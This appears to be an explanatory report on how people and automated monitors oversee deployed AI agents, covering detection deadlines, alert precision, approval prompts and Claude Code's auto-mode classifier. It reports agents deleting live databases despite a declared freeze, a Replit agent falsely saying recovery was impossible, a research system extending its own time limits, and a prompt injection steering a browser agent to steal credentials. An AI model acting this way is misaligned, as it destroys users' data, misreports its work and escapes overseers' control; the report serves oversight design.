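# Human monitoring of deployed AI agents: alerts, staffing and the limits of real-time oversight

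## How deployed agents are monitored and where people come in

Human monitoring of AI agents means that people, with the help of software, notice when an AI system working inside an organisation goes wrong, and stop it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a company's own software. Much of the practice comes from computer security, where teams of analysts have long watched company networks for intruders. It became urgent for AI in 2025 and 2026, as organisations deployed more agents on live systems than their staff could follow step by step.

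### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. The agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. An employee might give an agent the goal of opening an account if the applicant passes the checks. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns the goal into a plan. The software around the model then carries out the plan by using tools to fetch the credit file, compare the applicant's name with a sanctions list and write to the client database. If a step fails or the data conflict, the model revises the plan and continues.

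The employee has handed over judgement as well as work, since nobody told the agent which of two conflicting addresses to believe. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, calls the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model can fail at either step, by misreading the goal or by planning sensibly and then losing track of something halfway through.

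A trajectory is the full record of one agent's run. It contains what the agent read, what it did and, where the developer makes it available, its reasoning. For the bank's agent, it would hold the text of the passport scan, the credit bureau query and reply, the model's reasoning about the two addresses, and the command that opened the account. Reviewers who see only the finished product can be misled. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, agents appeared to complete tasks, but closer review traced the results to shortcuts, misaligned data or flawed references.

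### What can go wrong

Some failures are plain mistakes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, cites agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

An agent can also competently do something it was not authorized to do. Passi and Singh recount that the team at Sakana AI, while testing a system for automating research, noticed it trying to extend the time limit on its experiments when it should have made them run faster. OpenAI's models went much further in 2026, when they hacked the external systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

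An outsider may attack an agent by planting text that the model treats as an instruction (a "prompt injection"). Srikumar and Nguyen describe a web page that directed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. An outsider may also use an agent to attack others, as in the 2025 cyber-espionage that Stein mentions.

A reviewer needs different evidence in each of these cases. To recognise a mistake, the reviewer has to know the work. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that someone at the bank must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement call or a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. To recognise an action beyond the agent's authority, the reviewer has to know what the agent had permission to do. An attack may show only in what the agent read, since opening a page or sending a file looks routine to a reviewer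 who cannot see the planted text that prompted it.

### From the action to the stop

Suppose the bank's agent opens accounts for applicants whose documents don't match. A log records each action. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, reads the trajectory and flags it if it looks suspicious. A flag shown to a person is called an alert. The first person to look at the alert performs triage, which means dismissing it, investigating it or escalating it to someone with the authority to stop the agent. That person then has to do so, for instance by revoking the agent's access to the client database.

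Some organisations let monitoring software stop an agent without waiting for a person. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to people.

Every link in the chain takes time. Detection time runs from the start of a failure until a person knows of it. Response time runs from then until the failure stops. Written as sums:

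detection time = delay until the first suspicious action + logging delay + monitor's delay + wait in the queue + triage

response time = escalation + decision + carrying out the stop

In the bank example, with invented numbers, the agent misreads its instructions at 9:00 but does nothing visibly odd for 20 minutes. The log entry takes 1 minute to reach the monitor, which takes 3 minutes to flag it. The alert then waits in a queue for 24 minutes, and triage takes 7, so detection time is 55 minutes. Escalation takes another 10 minutes, the decision 15 and revoking access 5, so response time is 30 minutes. By then the agent has been opening bad accounts for most of an hour and a half. The monitor flagged the failure at 9:24, but that does not count as detection under the definition used here, because no person knew about it yet.

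Published accounts of incidents often don't separate the time taken to notice a problem from the time taken to decide what to do about it. Srikumar and Nguyen write that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before it was caught. An organisation that wanted to do better would need to know how much of those two hours each step took.

Speed is only half of it, since a monitor can be fast and still miss things. Three measures describe how well a monitor, or a person, separates real failures from harmless runs. Here is a hypothetical monitor that has read 10,000 trajectories:

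| | Real failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the monitor flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures: 8 of 108, or about 7%.

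A 1% false positive rate sounds excellent, and yet the person at the desk opens thirteen or fourteen alerts for every real failure. The reason is that failures are rare. If *p* is the share of trajectories that contain a failure, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If failures were ten times as common, the same monitor's precision would rise to about 45%. So unless a vendor also says how common failures were in the test, its precision figure is of very little use for predicting the alerts a buyer will get.

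### Where people check

People can oversee a deployed agent at three points. With an approval prompt, a person decides whether to allow an action before the agent takes it. With live watching, a person follows the agent as it works and can interrupt it. With review afterwards, a person reads trajectories once the agent has acted.

Approval prompts are the only one of these that can stop a bad action before it happens, but they demand a lot of attention. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit is workable for a handful of agents, but it gives up much of what people want agents for because, as Passi and Singh observe, an agent saves users little if they have to review every action.

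Passi and Singh argue that a pause button does not help someone watching an agent live if they cannot tell what the agent has done and when to press the button. The person must know the system well enough to expect its typical errors, see its actions clearly enough, and have real control over it. Reviewing the actions afterwards gives a person time to think, but the damage may already have been done, so the review's value depends on how soon it happens and whether anyone can undo the action.

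Passi and Singh also describe "steering", which means setting an agent's task, permissions and constraints before it starts. Steering reduces what people must check later. For example, an agent without write access to the client database cannot corrupt it.

### How much attention each agent gets

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gave a rare public count of the agents working inside one AI developer. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

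If 100 people (an invented number) did nothing but watch those 30,000 agents, each person would be responsible for 300. They could give each agent 12 seconds of attention an hour, enough to read about 50 words of its log at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. If they instead spent five minutes on each agent they looked at, they would cover 1,200 agents an hour, or 4% of the total. Either way, something other than a person has to choose what people read.

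The ratio of agent work to human time is also rising quickly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The agents' hours had overtaken the employees' only in March, as Inc. Russia reported from the same study. For each hour of agent work, the time employees spent on all their tasks therefore fell from roughly an hour in March to ten minutes in August. Even among non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week.

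Inc. Russia also reported that agents spent 80% of the time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, waiting for a person to answer. Agents do no damage while they wait, so if the 6 to 1 ratio includes waiting time, it overstates how much activity someone would have to watch. Anthropic's ratio is also probably much higher than that of an ordinary bank or hospital, because Anthropic builds these systems.

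Meanwhile, agents have gained more "action" tools, which alter something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, report that the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Their figure comes from Stein, who classified 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. The other two categories were perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it. Much of the rise in action tools came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

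The 65% figure weights tools by downloads. By simple count, action tools made up 36%, and about half of all tools could only read data. Downloads measure installations, not how often agents used the tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download data, and warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are piloting. The figure is therefore decent evidence of what developers want their agents to be able to do, but weaker evidence of what agents do in practice. The trend toward action tools still matters for monitoring, because an agent that makes an error with a payment tool has already sent the money, whereas a read-only agent's error stays in a draft until a person relies on it.

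### Is human attention the limit?

Human attention may limit the detection of failures, since people have so few seconds for each agent. Srikumar and Nguyen partly support this with a precedent from security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output", but their claim concerns output rather than detection. An organisation can catch every serious failure while work piles up waiting for approval, or miss failures while work flows smoothly.

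To test the claim about detection, researchers could keep the logs and monitors the same, add reviewers or give them more time per alert, and see whether they find more failures or find them sooner. If the competing claims are right, neither change should help much.

One competing explanation is that missing logs, rather than a shortage of reviewers' time, limit oversight. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractically expensive, and that the data are often split among several companies that do not share them. More time would not help a reviewer find a failure that left no record. Another explanation is that weak automated monitors fail to flag failures. Good monitoring also requires computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers for policy violations in model outputs at first added more than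 20% to the cost of running the model, though a less computationally intensive first check on all traffic later reduced the added cost to about 1%.

Reviewers' attention can be a minor limit on oversight in one organisation and the main limit in another. Suppose that in the first, agents fail 100 times, the logs capture 90 of the failures, the monitor flags half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the failures they are shown. People then learn of 36 failures. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 45, while a monitor that flagged 90% of the logged failures would raise it to about 65 with the same reviewers. In the second organisation, the monitor already flags 90% of the 90 logged failures, but reviewers are so overloaded that they open only a third of the alerts. They find at most 27 failures, and more staff could find up to 54 more.

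Making a monitor more sensitive usually means lowering the threshold at which it flags, which produces more false positives and takes up more of reviewers' time. Anthropic's monitoring passes only about 50 cases a week to people, according to Mint. A small team could read that many closely, so a missed failure would more likely have been filtered out than overlooked by a reviewer. Understaffing could still be the underlying cause if the company set the filter that tightly because it had few reviewers.

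Even when an alert tells a person of the failure within minutes, they may lack the authority to stop the agent, or hesitate because stopping it would interrupt a paying customer's work. Passi and Singh criticize current approaches for treating users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources for the job. In the bank example, doubling the triage staff might halve the queue and save 12 minutes, while letting the first analyst revoke the agent's access without asking anyone would save up to 25.

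## Setting the deadline for noticing a failure

How quickly people must notice a failing agent depends on how fast it does harm and how much of that harm they can undo. When harm builds up at a steady rate,

damage = rate of harm × (detection time + response time).

Suppose an agent corrupts 200 customer records a second. If someone notices after 5 minutes and needs 10 more to stop it, the agent will corrupt 180,000 records.

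An organisation can rearrange the formula to get a deadline. It decides how much damage it could accept, and then

time allowed for detection = acceptable damage ÷ rate of harm − response time.

If an agent corrupts 200 records a second, a company that can accept 150,000 corrupted records has 750 seconds to notice the failure and stop the agent. Stopping it takes 600 seconds, which leaves 150 for noticing. If the company can accept only 100,000, it has no time to notice, because the agent corrupts 120,000 records while it is being stopped. Better monitoring can't fix that, so the company has to stop the agent faster, slow it down or prevent the action altogether.

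The bank in the earlier example, which took 55 minutes to detect the failure and 30 to respond, can set a deadline in the same way. If the agent opens 12 bad accounts an hour and the bank can tolerate ten, the agent reaches that limit after 50 minutes. With a 30-minute response, people have 20 minutes to notice the failure. But the agent did nothing visibly odd for its first 20 minutes, so the bank would miss the deadline however many analysts it hired. Letting the first analyst revoke access would cut the response to 5 minutes and leave 45 for detection. The delay before the first odd action, the logging, the monitor and triage take 31 of those minutes, so alerts could wait in the queue for up to 14.

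The rate of harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since nobody knows beforehand what an agent will do wrong. A cautious substitute is the fastest rate the agent's permissions allow, such as the most payments its account can send in a minute.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The software was an order router rather than an AI agent, but few failures of fast automation have such a detailed public timeline. The trouble began five days earlier, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case.

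Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On 27 July staff began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. Switching Power Peg on would now make the router send orders without end.

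At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that identified the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money, but nobody used the emails to diagnose it then or after the opening.

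When trading began, the faulty server received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of its own, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts right at the opening, but they could not quickly tell what was wrong because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the accounts' limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

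Nearly all of the 45 minutes was therefore response time. Knight had no procedure to guide staff through a serious incident, and the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. That left the old function on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

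The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting ten minutes earlier might have saved roughly $100 million, though the average is rough because the final loss depended on what Knight got for the unwanted shares.

Only software could have enforced Knight's own limit on the account where the position built up. That limit was $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had bought and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. At an even pace, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so the position would have passed the limit within about a second, too fast for even a quick person to stop it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had not connected the account's limit to anything that could stop orders.

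Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

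### Agents that deleted live data

Sometimes a single action does all the harm, so the harm has no rate. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

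Crane noticed quickly and within ten minutes had posted a public message to the head of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Even an alert after one minute would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

The disruption lasted much longer. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails, and brought PocketOS back online from a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

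Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to both men's accounts, reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab explains in Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company kept separate disaster backups offsite, but its interface made them look unavailable. The deletion took nine seconds, but the disruption to PocketOS grew by the hour. Only a technical block could have stopped the deletion. The damage formula does apply to the disruption, nearly all of which passed before PocketOS reached someone who could make the half-hour repair.

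The earlier case at Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, depended on whether a person believed the damage could be undone. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent in July 2025 when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and his company, SaaStr, counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The warnings could not block anything because the agent still had direct access to the live data.

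The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. He told Fortune that in future he would challenge such an answer. Someone deciding how urgent a failure is should therefore check the database or ask its host whether the damage is permanent, rather than rely on the agent. The agent's remark that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds" calls for the same caution. Crane's nine seconds is a more reliable figure for how fast an agent can delete a database, though it too rests on one person's account.

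Until that week, Railway carried out deletions sent by software immediately, but gave a person who deleted the same data through the website 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since given both the 48 hours, which moves the deadline for noticing a deletion like the one at PocketOS from nine seconds to two days. A company where nobody looks until Monday would still miss the deadline for a deletion made on Friday afternoon, and would have to hope for a disaster backup.

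### How fast attackers move

An agent under an attacker's control may work faster than one that is making mistakes, and it may try to avoid notice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known figures. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Even two a second is 7,200 an hour, far more than anyone could read as they happened.

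Yet in Anthropic's examples of the attacks, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and for two to six hours to extract a database. A victim that paged someone within half an hour could have interrupted either attack while the agent was still working, even though nobody could have followed it action by action. The time from the first suspicious action to the serious harm therefore matters more for setting a deadline than the request rate does. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it could see only what the attackers did with its model.

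Security companies publish yearly figures for intrusions of all kinds, most of which do not involve an AI agent. These companies sell protection against fast attackers, so they have a reason to emphasise speed. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their move to other machines. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike calls that a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

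With its 55-minute detection time, the bank would on average find such an intruder already on a second machine. Its monitor flagged the failure after 24 minutes, so an automatic block on the affected account at that point could have narrowly prevented an average breakout. Neither the monitor nor the analyst would have caught the 27-second breakout in time.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Much of that fall occurred because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The figure doesn't measure how quickly a typical intruder reaches other machines. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, according to Help Net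 Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Costs can also run up quickly without any movement between machines. CrowdStrike's later report on threat hunting (2026) describes a campaign of "LLMjacking", the theft of access to AI models that someone else pays for. The campaign made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A spending cap could stop it, but a person would hardly have had time to open the alert.

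### Stakes, reversibility and reach

An organisation with hundreds of agents cannot calculate a deadline for every action, and needs some way of deciding which ones to study. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in 2025, proposes three criteria:

- Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. An agent that handles financial data or can change critical systems ranks high. One that schedules meetings or summarises text ranks low.
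- Reversibility is how easily people can correct an action once the agent has taken it. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools, or remembers earlier sessions, has more of them than one that follows a fixed workflow.

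Each criterion affects the deadline differently. Higher stakes reduce the damage an organisation could accept. Reversibility determines which harms count and how long people have to undo them. Agents with wider affordances can cause harm faster, and their failures can take longer to detect because they are more likely to be subtle or to spread from step to step.

The criteria have to be considered together. An email confirming a lunch is irreversible, but it isn't important enough to wake anyone. A change to a hospital's medication records may be easy to reverse on the computer and still hurt a patient if a nurse acts on it first. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, which Partnership on AI counts as reversible in its examples, but it also had access to live data. The systems an agent's credentials can reach are therefore a better guide than the environment it is assigned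 to.

### Matching the check to the speed of harm

The quickest way for an organisation to choose a check is to compare how long the agent would need to do unacceptable damage with how long staff would need, on an ordinary night, to notice a failure and stop the agent. If the damage would come first, people can only help by deciding whether to allow an action before the agent takes it.

| Time until the damage is unacceptable | Check | Examples | What the check depends on |
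|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A technical block, or a person's approval before the action | Deleting a live database; exceeding a trading limit | The agent having no other route to the same action |
| Minutes to hours | An alert that pages someone on call | Opening bad accounts; copying a database over several hours | The person being able to stop the agent, and doing so in time |
| Days or longer | Review afterwards | Errors in a draft report; a deletion that people can undo for 48 hours | Reviews happening more often than the deadline |

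The boundaries vary between organisations. The bank needs 85 minutes to stop an agent after a failure starts, so for now it should treat harm that takes half an hour as if it took seconds. A company whose staff have stopped an agent within ten minutes in a drill could rely on the person on call to handle the same harm.

The rows apply to actions, and a single agent usually needs more than one row. PocketOS could have blocked deletions of live data, paged someone if the agent started changing large numbers of reservations, and read its ordinary code changes the next day. Partnership on AI also recommends layering controls before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches every failure.

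Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards suits slow harm only if someone actually does the review. A team that reads trajectories every Monday may not see a Tuesday failure for six days, and then needs time to respond. Slow failures are also easy to leave running, which is why security teams track dwell time, or how long an intruder is present before anyone detects them.

### What blocks and approvals cost

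Organisations use agents because they are fast, but blocks and approvals slow them down. If an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, the approvals add four hours to every hour of work, and the person can do nothing else in that time. Blocks also sometimes stop legitimate work. An organisation that let the hypothetical monitor from earlier halt every run it flagged would interrupt 100 harmless runs to catch eight failures.

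Most of that delay comes from checking actions that could do little harm. If only three of the 120 can do irreversible damage, approving just those three adds six minutes. The operators of the espionage campaign also worked this way, spending two to ten minutes on review and approval for every one to four hours Claude spent finding and exploiting a weakness. Anthropic's figures leave out how long Claude waited for the operators, but they show that an operation can include a few well-placed approvals and still be very fast.

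Limits on permissions don't delay an agent that stays within its task. The agent used an access token (a kind of password for software) that Crane's company had created to manage web domains, but the same token could delete databases. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replied that tokens restricted to one project did exist, though he conceded that Railway's process had made the broadest one the easiest to get. Either way, a token that worked only for domains would have blocked the deletion.

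In staged execution, an agent prepares its changes somewhere harmless and a person releases them together. Railway lets users review a batch of changes before any take effect, which replaces many interruptions with one. After Lemkin's loss, Replit introduced automatic separation between the development and live databases. According to its recovery guide, Replit now keeps later development changes away from live data, and users can return a development database to an earlier checkpoint. An agent can then work at full speed on the development database, and people need to be careful only when they publish.

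Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The advice is sensible, but he works for a company that sells these features and gives no measurements of how much delay they add or how many failures they prevent. Staging also depends on whether the person who releases a batch reads it properly, and a large batch is harder to read than a single command.

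Another difficulty, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, is that constraints alone work only if people can predict failures. Crane's company had not predicted that a token for domains could delete its database. Some limits, though, require little foresight. A cap on Knight's total position would have worked whether the cause was old code, test data or something nobody had thought of, because it depended only on what the router sent out. Similarly, a cap on the number of records an agent may change per minute gives people more time to notice a failure, whatever its cause. If the agent in the first example could corrupt only 20 records a second, it would corrupt 18,000 in the same 15 minutes. However, a legitimate bulk update would take ten times as long unless someone raised the cap, and they would then have to remember to lower it again.

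## What people catch and miss when they approve or watch

An approval prompt protects a database only if the person reading it notices the dangerous command among the harmless ones. The best public data on whether people do this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

### How users answer prompts

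Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic does not say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users, so the acceptance rate may not have risen.

Many users also let the agent act without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a script can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

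People let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about their 750th session, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

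The two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every command can refuse the next one and has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who has switched on automatic approval can step in only by interrupting. So experienced users seem to be moving from approval prompts to live watching. It is unclear whether they catch more failures that way, because people also interrupt to add a request or because they have changed their minds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting a default setting to suit their preferences.

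### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and two users each accept 97%. A careful user refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless commands she would rather run differently, while a careless one refuses 30 at random and lets through nine or ten of the dangerous ones.

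To tell these users apart, someone would have to know which commands were dangerous and count how many of those each user refused. The time spent on each prompt would also help, because nobody can read a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, although that may be enough for a command the user has seen a hundred times.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they would have done the work another way, so the 39% is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

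Interviews give some support to Anthropic's reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A product that inferred what a user wants from past approvals would be relying partly on approvals given under time pressure.

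### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic also directly measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only its text had changed.

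Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
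|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and about 5% of those it allowed. So the testers were a poor backup on the commands the classifier missed, although six catches are too few to say how poor.

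Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 5% of them after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and people who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even so, Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, so many would spend much of the day past the fiftieth prompt.

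Developers working on their own code might do better than testers with nothing at stake. But a real agent's dangerous command often looks like a reasonable step in the task, which makes it harder to spot than a clearly dangerous one. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that favours its classifier, and published this one while announcing that it was switching most individual and team users to auto mode. It would take a lot of bias to reverse a gap of 13.6% to 89%, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers in general catch dangerous commands.

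Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, and because Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

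### The classifier's own errors

In auto mode, read-only actions go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can reverse those edits later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

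Anthropic tested both passes on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out of the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces the wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but the classifier then misses about nine of the 52 real oversteps instead of three or four. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out every overstep that nobody noticed.

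In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history. The user knows what they meant by "clean up", which gives them an advantage over the classifier if they are still paying attention.

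Other tests gave very different miss rates. When the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work, the classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the classifier had an 81% miss rate across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The miss rate depends mostly on how ambiguous the cases are and which actions reach the classifier, so a company would need to test it on cases from its own work in which agents overstepped before deciding which prompts to drop.

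### What the prompt contains

Even an attentive person can't judge a command from a prompt that doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without a prompt, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information (some reports involved both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

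According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Some products offer a before-and-after view for file edits, but these are often the easiest actions to undo.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

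The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions still reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. People may have relaxed because they believed their rules had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's comparison can't establish that.

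Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, and that people who had to approve every action blocked about 60%. The second figure is more than four times the rate for Anthropic's testers, who had more experience with software. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language. More than a third of those actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Older research on how people search for things suggests that this rarity alone could explain part of the gap.

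### Rare faults and long watches

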